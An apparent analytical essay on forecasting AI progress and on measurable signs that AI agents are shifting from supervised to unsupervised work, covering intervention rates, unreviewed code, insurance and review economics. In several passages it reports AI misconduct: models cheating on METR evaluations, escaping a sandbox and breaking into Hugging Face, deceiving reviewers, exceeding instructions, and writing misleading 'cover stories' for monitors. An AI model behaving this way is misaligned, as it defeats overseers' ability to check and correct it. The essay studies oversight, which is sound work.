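Erdil accepts that AI is improving fast but doubts that it will set off an explosion. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gives a 10–20% chance that better AI will keep finding much better uses for a fixed supply of computing, fitting a decade of progress into about six months. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. A 20% forecast that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 will get a Brier score of 0.64 if it does and 0.04 if it doesn't.

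His forecasts for 2027 would have sounded wildly optimistic a few years ago. He expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online store for PC games, and robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed. Both forecasts are worth watching because they are easy to check and involve tasks unlike mathematical proof.

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, takes a similar view in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). He expects language models to become superhuman at engineering large computing systems within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments much easier but won't make the resulting models very different in kind.

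Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two longtime critics of the AI industry, doubt that the recent achievements were as large as they looked. In a September 2026 essay for MIT Technology Review, published in Japan as *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* (Gebru and Bender, 2026), they argue that outside experts found the summer's mathematical results less novel than the companies had suggested. They also argue that incidents in which AI models hacked other companies mainly revealed poor security, and that calling a model "rogue" shifts blame from the company to its product.

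The essay has a good point about blame. OpenAI was responsible for the test that two of its models escaped in July, when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face. But exploiting a weakness takes some skill, so weak security doesn't rule out a capable model. Novelty is also the wrong standard for judging most forecasts. A proof that combines known ideas can still settle a question that people failed to answer for decades, and the Riemann hypothesis was settled two months after the essay was published. The essay can't be scored, because it gives no date by which anything will or won't happen.

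The skeptics' strongest remaining claims are about supervision. Agents still do worse when success is hard to define, as in choosing research directions. They also cheat, and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR couldn't reliably measure its time horizon. Rare errors matter most when someone is trying to cause them. Marcus cites a large 2025 study in which attackers got past even the most secure agent 1.45% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 77% chance of at least one success. Newer agents may resist better, but their failure rate would have to be far lower to deter an attacker with unlimited attempts.

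### Did they move the goalposts?

In December 2025, Patel defended moving the goalposts. He said that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. Since it couldn't, he concluded that work requires more abilities than he had realized. Updating this way is sensible as long as the old forecast is still graded by its original wording. Patel's forecasts can be graded that way because he gives dates and describes tasks, and he reversed his view openly.

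Other skeptics' predictions are harder to judge. Kambhampati's group called o1 a "large reasoning model" and treated it as a new kind of system, though it still writes one token at a time. Brooks predicted something beyond deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks, but he counted language models as fulfilling the prediction even though they are a product of deep learning. Marcus's forecast that "neurosymbolic" AI would become more prominent is also hard to judge, because the term means combining neural networks with older, rule-based software, and a language model that uses a proof checker might qualify.

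Optimists do this at least as much. On July 25, 2026, Sam Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Mapping Ignorance's *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026) compares this with the 1993 definition by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, in which machines exceed human intelligence and improve themselves so fast that people can no longer predict or control what happens. The article objects that a model can't change itself while it runs, but this overlooks that companies already use their current models to help train the next ones. Still, people direct that process, and models remain worse than people at many ordinary jobs, so Altman's claim is wrong by Vinge's definition.

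Dario Amodei's forecasts also need interpretation. In January 2025 he told the Financial Times that AI would be able to do what a PhD student or early-career professional can do that year. AI could roughly match them on exam questions but could not do their jobs. He also defended his forecast that AI would write 90% of code by applying it to Anthropic and a few other companies. Elon Musk guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025, and it clearly wasn't.

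When his hosts mentioned predictions of an intelligence explosion in 2026 or 2027, Schmidt replied that it would probably take one and a half to two times as long. If the wait is counted from July 2025, that would move a prediction for the end of 2027 to between early 2029 and mid-2030.

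## What would show that agents are moving from supervised to unsupervised work?

Skeptics and optimists now disagree more about whether anyone can stop checking agents' work than about what agents can do. Benchmarks can't resolve this, because how much people supervise an agent may not match how much supervision it needs. Better evidence would come from signposts, which are observable changes that would show agents are moving to unsupervised work.

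### What makes a good signpost

A good indicator can be observed from outside the company, so nobody has to trust the company's own account. It is hard to game and involves work where someone loses money, customers or legal standing if the agent proves unreliable. It must also be able to fall, because a measure that only rises can't show that people have gone back to checking the agent's work.

Benchmark scores do badly by these standards. A company loses little if its score is misleading, and the best score on record never falls. Models can also cheat, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on METR's tasks. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November update that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

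The length of time an agent runs without stopping seems a more promising measure, since it comes from real work. In its February 2026 study of agent use, Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The longest 0.1% of turns grew to over 45 minutes, but the median stayed at about 45 seconds. After mid-January the longest turns got somewhat shorter, while the number of users doubled.

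An influx of newcomers can cause such a fall even if nobody changes their habits. If newcomers double the number of turns but never start a long one, the longest 0.1% of all turns will be the longest 0.2% of the established users' turns, so the cutoff drops. Faster output can also shorten turns without reducing autonomy. Anthropic offers a mode in which the model writes 2.5 times as fast, which could cut a 45-minute turn to 18 minutes.

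### What disengagement reports got wrong

The intervention rate, or how often a person stops, corrects or takes over from an agent, measures supervision more directly. But driverless cars show how badly it can mislead. California requires companies that test these cars to report their disengagements each year, meaning the times when the self-driving system failed or safety required the driver to take over. Journalists used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement.

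For 2019, the Chinese company Baidu reported six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, or one every 18,050 miles. Waymo reported one every 13,219 miles. Baidu had the better rate, but Waymo had driven more than ten times as far, and in 2020 it opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix. Six disengagements are also too few to give a precise rate, and Baidu's true figure could easily have been anywhere from one every 8,300 miles to one every 49,000 miles.

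The numbers were small, and they also depended on each company's judgment of which takeovers safety had really required. A company that told its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt would get a worse number than one that told them to wait, and quiet suburban roads were easier to drive than downtown San Francisco. The reports also covered only testing, not commercial service, where the public had the most reason to know how often the cars needed help.

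Removing the driver was a much better sign. Anyone could check by looking through the window, and the company could no longer blame a driver for a crash. The company could also reverse the change, as GM did when it suspended Cruise's service in 2023. But an empty driver's seat doesn't always mean that a car is unsupervised. Tesla's Austin service began in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and Waymo's cars still rely on remote staff.

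### Interruptions and requests for help

In Anthropic's data, experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often than newcomers do. This could be because they approve fewer actions before the agent takes them, and they may also give it harder tasks. The higher rate is therefore not clear evidence that Claude Code works worse for them, as it might seem if interruptions were read like the disengagements in a self-driving car report.

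The unit of measurement also matters, because an experienced user can interrupt a larger share of turns than a newcomer but interrupt less often per hour of agent work. A newcomer who interrupts 5% of 45-second turns does so four times per hour, while an experienced user who interrupts 9% of two-minute turns does so 2.7 times.

Many interruptions aren't caused by mistakes, so a useful intervention rate would count corrections separately. Anthropic found that 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user had received enough help to continue alone, and in 5% the user changed the requirements.

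A measure of supervision would also count the times an agent asks for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. On those complex tasks, counting only interruptions would miss over half of the times Claude asked or was interrupted. It would also reward developers for training agents to guess instead of asking.

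An intervention rate means little without a success rate, because people also intervene less when they stop watching. Anthropic's figures for its own staff are therefore more persuasive than the public ones, since interventions fell while the agent's success rate rose. But Claude classified the sessions and judged whether they succeeded, and outsiders can't check its judgments.

### Automatic approval

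While manual approval was Claude Code's default, users had to choose full automatic approval, so experienced users' greater use of it was a fairly good sign of trust. Because Anthropic changed the default on three plans in August 2026, the share of sessions with automatic approval will be high even if users trust the agent no more than before. The number of people who switch back to manual approval is now more informative, particularly at companies where something has gone wrong.

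Other companies build their own agents through Anthropic's public API. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through it, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. One reason is that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them.

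The 73% figure probably overstates how often humans were involved during the work, because Claude did the classifying and sometimes detected a human where there was none. It may still understate supervision overall, because Anthropic can't see whether customers check the results afterwards. Such checks are common in software engineering, which accounted for nearly half of the calls.

Growth in the share of actions that are both irreversible and taken with no human in the loop would be stronger evidence of unsupervised work than growth in automatic approval, which mostly covers harmless commands. Only 0.8% of the actions in the sample appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If people supervised these as often as other actions, about 0.2% of the sample (27% × 0.8%), or roughly 2,200 actions, would be irreversible with no human in the loop. The real number could be much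 lower, since people have more reason to watch irreversible actions.

Delegation can also fall while models improve. In August 2025, for the first time, people handed Claude tasks more often than they worked through them with it. The Decoder reports that this later reversed, with 52% of use collaborative and 45% automated. The share of conversations in which Claude completed a task with no follow-up questions fell from 39% to 32%. Anthropic suspects that new features, such as file creation and memory, encouraged people to stay involved. These figures are only loosely related to agents, but they show why less delegation doesn't by itself mean that a model has failed.

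### Code that nobody reads

AI's share of new code at Google rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by fall 2025 and then to 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. But the company says human developers still review this code.

The share of code merged without human review would be much more informative, but no large AI company publishes it regularly. The nearest public figure is from October 2026, when people still had to steer or contribute to 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes. People may still have reviewed the other 12%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from the same month, concludes that some parts of AI research are becoming automated but humans remain involved.

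Supervision could change a lot even if the official review rate stayed at 100%. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers produced about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before, mostly by directing and reviewing Claude. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But an engineer who used to spend one hour a day reviewing code would need eight hours to review eight times as much with the same care. Either engineers now do little besides review, or they read less carefully, or software does some of the reviewing.

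Measuring this shift requires tracking faults as well as the review rate. If a company stops reviewing half its changes and the share it has to undo stays the same, the reviews probably weren't catching much. If that share rises and the company brings reviewers back, the move to unsupervised work has reversed.

People also supervise by deciding what to build. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that people made most of the planning decisions, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. If agents took over more of the planning, that would be a bigger change than another rise in the share of code that AI writes.

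### Anthropic's chart of automated research

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic also published its own figures, including a chart of the share of research tasks at each level of automation over time. Campbell (2026) reported the main figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

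Claude can "lead" a task under human supervision, so the share of tasks it leads could reach 100% while people still supervise every one. The level that matters for unsupervised work is the one at which nobody has to supervise.

Forecasters have already extrapolated the chart, as Lifland and colleagues did for one of their 2027 dates. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's reading that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could almost fully automate it by the end of that year.

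These dates depend heavily on how the share grows. Suppose it was 1% in February and 26% in August. If it keeps growing by 25 percentage points every six months, it passes 50% in February 2027 and 90% in late November 2027. If it instead follows an S-shaped logistic curve, it would have passed 50% in October 2026 and will pass 90% in January 2027. One new figure from Anthropic could largely settle which curve is closer, as long as the company sorts tasks the same way. But the share measures supervised work, so neither curve gives a date for the end of supervision.

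Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its systems and data so they can monitor these numbers. That would make the chart harder to manipulate, though outsiders would still depend on what the evaluators could publish, as they did with METR's heavily redacted assessment. Anthropic also expects its figures to change if companies agree to slow down, so a fall in the automated share could result from that agreement rather than from any problem with the agents.

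### Agents per supervisor

The more agents a person supervises, the less attention each can get. At OpenAI's October average of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, a researcher who did nothing but supervise could spend at most 84 minutes checking each agent workday. At 100 agent workdays per person, that would fall to under five minutes, enough to read a summary but not to check a day of work.

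Robotaxis have already moved further toward unsupervised work. In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Nobody could watch 43 cars at once, so most must be driving unsupervised at any given moment.

The ratio of agents to people is easier to inflate for software agents, because one agent can start ten helpers and leave the person with the same amount to check. A better measure would be finished jobs per person in a department whose workload outsiders know, such as insurance claims. It would count contractors among the people, since a company could otherwise raise its ratio by outsourcing the checking.

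### Who pays when an agent is wrong

A company's willingness to accept liability for an agent's mistakes would be a good sign of this shift, because the company loses money if it has misjudged the agent. The business that uses an agent usually pays for the agent's mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Software vendors usually cap their liability in their standard contracts, often at about what the customer has paid them.

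A vendor would show real confidence in an unsupervised agent by agreeing to cover a customer's full losses from it, but only if customers were already using it. In 2015 Volvo promised to accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself, but the promise cost it nothing because it had no such car on sale.

Insurance premiums could be even more informative, because they would give the company buying the policy a failure estimate from someone with money at stake, which no benchmark provides. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 refunds a year, each wrongful refund costs $200, and an insurer charges $40,000 a year to cover them. The insurer loses money if more than 200 refunds are wrong, so it must expect an error rate below 0.2%.

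Specialist insurers began selling cover for AI errors in 2025, some of it through Lloyd's of London. But in January 2026 new standard clauses became available that let American insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. An exclusion is only weak evidence that agents are unreliable, because one faulty model could cause claims from thousands of customers at once, and insurers dislike that risk even when each failure is rare. Cover can also be misleading evidence of unsupervised work, because a policy's small print may require a person to approve every payment.

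### Required signatures

Laws and company rules often require a person to approve a decision, and removing such a rule is a public act. European data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Britain loosened its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most such decisions if the company informs people and lets them ask for human intervention. This change permits unsupervised work, but companies may still keep a person involved.

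In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the start-up Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, after which the system could act without them. This rule is a good model because it states in advance when supervision ends. But by the formula Kalra and Paddock applied to cars, 250 renewals without a mistake would show with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1.2%, which is poor assurance for any error that could seriously hurt a patient.

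Rules can also lag behind practice. A company could still require an employee to sign every refund long after anyone has stopped checking them, since signing 1,000 in an eight-hour day leaves about 29 seconds for each. Anthropic advises governments against requiring people to approve every action an agent takes, because experienced users tend to monitor agents and step in when necessary. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from lighter rules, but its data support the claim about experienced users.

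### Readings that would mark a change

The thresholds below are judgment calls, set high enough that ordinary growth in the use of agents shouldn't cross them. Crossing several in the same kind of work would be much stronger evidence than crossing one. For example, a bank might stop requiring a signature for refunds, buy insurance that doesn't require human approval, and move the staff who check the work to other jobs. Gartner's forecast that companies will demote autonomous agents describes the opposite change, though it would be more useful if it counted agents instead of companies.

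| Signpost | Present reading | Change to unsupervised work | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions, including the agent's requests for help | 3.3 human interventions per session at Anthropic in December 2025, not counting requests for help | Fewer than one per 100 tasks for six months, with spot checks finding no rise in errors | The rate doubles on the same kinds of task |
| Automatic approval | Over 40% of experienced users' sessions in early 2026; the default on three Claude Code plans since August | Most large customers allow it for payments, deletions and messages to customers | A vendor restores manual approval as the default |
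| Code merged without human review | No regular public figure; people steer or contribute to 88% of changes at Google DeepMind | A large company merges half its changes unread, with no rise in faults | The company requires review again |
| Automated research | Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, under supervision | Outside evaluators confirm that most tasks need no supervision | The share falls in two reports in a row without a deliberate slowdown |
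| Agents per supervisor | 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day at OpenAI | 100 or more, with no checking moved to contractors | The company hires people to check agents' work |
| Liability | Specialist cover exists, but general policies can exclude AI | Major insurers cover agents' errors without requiring human approval | Insurers withdraw the cover or add an approval rule |
| Required signatures | A looser British law and a prescription pilot in Utah | Several large jurisdictions drop the signature for a whole class of serious decisions | A regulator restores it after an accident |

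## Is agent autonomy limited by what agents can do or by what people will let them do?

Work can stay supervised because agents aren't reliable enough to do it alone, or because people won't allow it even when they are. Forecasters need to distinguish these cases because a trend in time horizons predicts unsupervised work only where ability is the obstacle.

### Two explanations

The argument that autonomy is limited by what agents can do starts with cost. Once agents' work no longer needs checking, companies that stop paying people to check it can charge less than those that don't. Reluctance to leave agents unsupervised should therefore fade soon after they become reliable and cheap. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, attributes a moral version of this argument to Dario Amodei and others, who think that refusing to hand over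 control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters better than any person. Proponents compare this to driving, which they say people should mostly give up if statistics show that driverless cars are safer.

Robotaxis give the argument some support. In a 2025 survey by AAA, the American motoring association, only 13% of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving car. In 2026, Waymo was giving about 51,000 driverless rides a day in California. Waymo's passengers aren't typical drivers, but a service can grow for years by serving the minority who are willing to ride.

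Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University made the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argue that invention of AI methods, product development, and adoption by people and organizations move at different speeds, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. In World Bank slides of the same title, Narayanan lists safety, learning curves, organizational change, and laws and norms as limits on how fast this can happen. He told the publisher Tim O'Reilly that adoption depends on how fast people can change their behavior, and pointed to how few people used reasoning models. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs, so in their view supervision would become more common as agents improve.

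Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but think human and organizational change will be the bottleneck. AI's success in mathematics therefore doesn't refute their argument. They cite the resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. But they also report that in their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote, so ability was also a limit there.

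The original essay describes a median outcome without giving probabilities, so it can't be given a Brier score. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, considers the framework correct unless there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project expects something close to such a discontinuity in 2027, so part of the disagreement is about AI research rather than institutions. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI's effects may be gradual at first without AI being like past technologies. The objection to the word "normal" is fair, but past technologies are still the best evidence of how fast companies reorganize.

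### When it pays to stop checking

A simple rule combines the two explanations. Suppose an agent does a task correctly with probability p, and an error that nobody catches costs L. A human review costs r and catches a share d of errors. Without review, the expected loss per task is (1 − p) × L. With review, the company pays r and still expects to lose (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L. Skipping the review is cheaper when

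(1 − p) × d × L < r.

If a review costs $20 and catches 80% of errors, and an uncaught error costs $1,000, skipping the review saves money once the agent succeeds more than 97.5% of the time (0.025 × 0.8 × $1,000 = $20). If an uncaught error costs $100,000, the agent has to succeed more than 99.975% of the time. That failure rate is 100 times lower, or two more nines of reliability. At 12 to 39 months per nine, the range calculated earlier from METR's data, the task with the costlier errors would stay supervised for two to six and a half years longer.

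Ability determines p, while institutions influence the other three quantities. For example, a court that holds companies liable for their agents' mistakes raises L for those companies, and a shortage of qualified reviewers raises r. A better agent and a lower cost of errors can each end the supervision of the same task, so there is no general answer to whether ability or permission is the limit.

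For much work in late 2026, agents are clearly not capable enough to go unsupervised. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If checking a task takes $100 of a researcher's time and catches 80% of errors, skipping the check saves money only if an uncaught error costs less than about $230. A wrong result that misleads a research team for a day costs far more, so a sensible company would keep checking even if no laws or worried managers required it.

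### Blame, disasters and shared faults

The rule assumes that whoever decides also bears the loss. Suppose an agent succeeds 99% of the time and each error costs the company $1,000. A $20 review that prevents $8 of the $10 expected loss isn't worth its cost, so the company should drop it. But a manager who would be blamed for an unreviewed error might treat it as a $3,000 loss, in which case the review prevents $24 of expected losses and seems worth keeping. A company can also review too little. If customers bear $800 of each $1,000 loss, the company saves money by dropping reviews once the agent succeeds 87.5% of the time, although reviews are worth their cost up to 97.5% when customers' losses are counted.

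Rare disasters make L, the average loss per error, hard to estimate. If one error in 1,000 costs $10 million and the rest cost $1,000 each, the average is about $11,000 and the required success rate is 99.8%. But a company that looks at its first 100 errors has a 90% chance of seeing no disaster, in which case it would conclude that 97.5% is enough. The rule also uses average losses, which is reasonable for a large bank but not for a small firm that a single $10 million loss would bankrupt.

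Errors may also share a cause. An agent that does 100,000 tasks a year at 99.975% success makes 25 errors on average. They might be spread over the year, or they might come from a faulty update that has a 1-in-40 chance each year of causing 1,000 errors at once. The average is the same, but at $100,000 per error the faulty update would cost $100 million.

Finally, the company has to know p. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 97.5% of the time takes about 120 reviewed tasks without an error, or $2,400 of reviews, by the formula Kalra and Paddock used for cars. Showing 99.975% takes about 12,000 tasks, or $240,000, and more if reviewers miss some errors. An agent could therefore be good enough for high-stakes work well before anyone can show it. Until then, a manager may keep checking the agent's work for lack of evidence rather than out of stubbornness.

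### Evidence that people hold back

Psychologists have found that people judge a machine's mistakes harshly. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants chose whether to tie their pay to forecasts made by a statistical model or by a person. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the person. A 2018 follow-up by the same researchers found that people were much more willing to rely on an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. This suggests that a stop button or an editable plan could lead people to delegate more, even if the agent itself did not improve.

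But people don't always distrust machines. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that ordinary people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Experienced forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight, which made their forecasts less accurate. Doctors, lawyers and senior engineers, who often have to sign off on an agent's work, might behave like those forecasters. All three studies used simple numerical estimates, though, so they are only indirect evidence about agents that send emails or edit code.

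In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao, Zope and colleagues surveyed 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks from their own jobs. Workers favored having an agent automate 46% of the tasks. For nearly half of the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than AI experts considered necessary. Part of that gap may reflect workers' knowledge of which unusual cases come up, rather than reluctance. Workers also rarely decide alone what their employer automates.

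Laws that require a person's decision are the clearest evidence that permission can be the limit, because they apply however well an agent performs. In California, since January 2025, a health insurer can refuse care as medically unnecessary only if a licensed physician or another qualified health professional makes that decision. In US federal courts, a lawyer has to sign each filing and answers for its contents. In 2023 a judge fined two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

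A required signature doesn't guarantee that anyone checks the work. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 refused claims, which a computer system had flagged for them. Cigna disputed this account of its process. If a review is that quick, d is probably close to zero, and the signature mainly determines who takes the blame.

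### Evidence that reluctance gives way

The best evidence of people giving up supervision comes from a software company that wanted more output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests, or proposed code changes, per engineer within a year. Developers went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. AI probably accounted for only part of that rise, and the researchers' main estimate of its effect is a 1.46-fold increase.

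The company didn't have enough reviewers for all this code. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold because the company had also grown, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold.

| Review of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If these shares cover the same months as the totals, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. Both before and after, people approved about half of all pull requests without commenting. Late in the period, the company began to approve some changes automatically.

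The delegation rule helps explain this. When reviewers have twice as much to read, each review takes time from another, so r rises. AI review also leaves fewer errors for people to find. Suppose 8% of changes contain an error that would cost $1,000. A $20 human review that catches 80% of errors prevents $64 of losses. If an AI reviewer first removes three quarters of the errors, the human review prevents only $16 of losses, less than it costs. A company can therefore stop human review even if the agent that writes the code has not improved.

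The share of changes that developers had to undo stayed flat, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also an unusually favorable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new programs. Most changes to business software are easy to undo, so L was probably low. The study is good evidence that companies relax supervision under pressure when mistakes do little damage, but we can't infer much from it about hospitals or banks.

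People at the company stopped reading some code because there was too much of it, so the view that people delegate to agents once they have proved reliable doesn't explain this case. The view that institutions are slow to change doesn't explain it either, because the company changed its review process within a year. Adoption has been slower elsewhere, and the companies in Gartner's surveys deployed agents at about half the rate they had planned.

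### Developers who hold back their own models

An AI company can also delay unsupervised work by not training or releasing a model. OpenAI did this several times in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August the company paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. The decision came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, or isolated test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited as reasons the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that the upcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. A second pause ran from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

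In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. Both faults are especially serious in an unsupervised agent. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) describes a decision not to release the model, while *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a delay. For customers the delay was short, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November.

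Future delays could be longer. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The release date of a new agent would then depend partly on how fast people can investigate its behavior. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* expects customers to wait longer for autonomous agents, and puts the extra computing for safety during development at 20%.

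Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that caution of this kind will be enough. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates and reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want to stop training new models. According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Because the sources are anonymous, outsiders can't tell how common these doubts are, but OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra makes them more credible.

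This kind of restraint is hard to class as a limit of either ability or permission, because the models can do the work but may not do what people want. The delegation rule works badly for such models. It only compares reviewing with not reviewing, and leaves out the option of not using the model, which becomes a serious one when the model can deceive its reviewers. Suppose an agent succeeds 99% of the time, each uncaught error costs $100,000, and the agent hides its mistakes so well that a $20 review catches only 20% of them instead of 80%. The rule then lowers the success rate needed to skip the review from 99.975% to 99.9%, because the review has become less useful. But the expected cost per task with review has risen from $220 to $820, so if the task is worth $500, the company shouldn't use the agent at all.

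Some employees would keep the strongest models for internal use. Agents inside AI companies could then become far more autonomous than anything the public can buy, and METR's chart of public models would level off while ability kept rising. A spokesperson for Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Competition may also limit restraint, because a company that pauses alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) describes a split in September over calls for a coordinated slowdown. Jackson approves of OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra but thinks a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

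### The dispute over handing over decisions

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should ever let superintelligent AI make important decisions for them. Mills reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority to AI. Amodei had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman said he wanted people to keep control of the future.

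Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favors surrendering human free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He also accused rival chief executives of offering slogans, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

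They disagree less than their quarrel suggests. They all sell agents that act without approval at each step, and none publicly wants AI to govern people without their consent. The difficult cases, such as medical decisions and weapons, are in between. Mills notes that Amodei also wants people to keep many decisions for themselves, even where AI would decide better. No success rate is high enough to hand over those decisions, because people value making them themselves. A trend in reliability therefore can't predict when, or whether, such work will become unsupervised.

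### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different pattern.

| Observation | Ability is the limit | Permission is the limit | Developers' restraint is the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| When delegation rises | Soon after a better model comes out | After a change in a default, a law or an insurance policy, with the same model | After a company releases a model it had held back |
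| Which work stays supervised | Work that agents often get wrong | Work that agents rarely get wrong but where errors are costly or someone has to sign | Work outside AI companies that stronger agents already do alone inside them |
| Blind comparison of agents with staff | Agents do worse | Agents do as well, but people still check them | Public agents do worse and unreleased ones do as well |

A rise in output after a model release is weak evidence that the model caused it. A study by He and colleagues looked for jumps in output after three model releases, then ran the same test on a made-up release in August 2025, when no new model came out. The made-up release seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones, because developers' use of AI was rising throughout. To separate the effect of rules from that of the model, researchers need to compare groups that have the same model but different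 rules. Anthropic's August change to Claude Code's default created two such groups, because it left out enterprise customers. Those customers differ from the others in other ways, but Anthropic could compare how each group's delegation and errors changed after that date.

An experiment would be more convincing. An employer could let an agent handle 10,000 small refunds, have staff review a random half before the money goes out, and audit all of them a month later. The audit would measure the agent's success rate, the cost of its errors and the share of errors that reviewers catch. The employer already knows the rule's other input, the cost of a review. If, under the rule, the reviews were not worth keeping and the employer kept them anyway, something other than the agent's ability would be limiting its autonomy.
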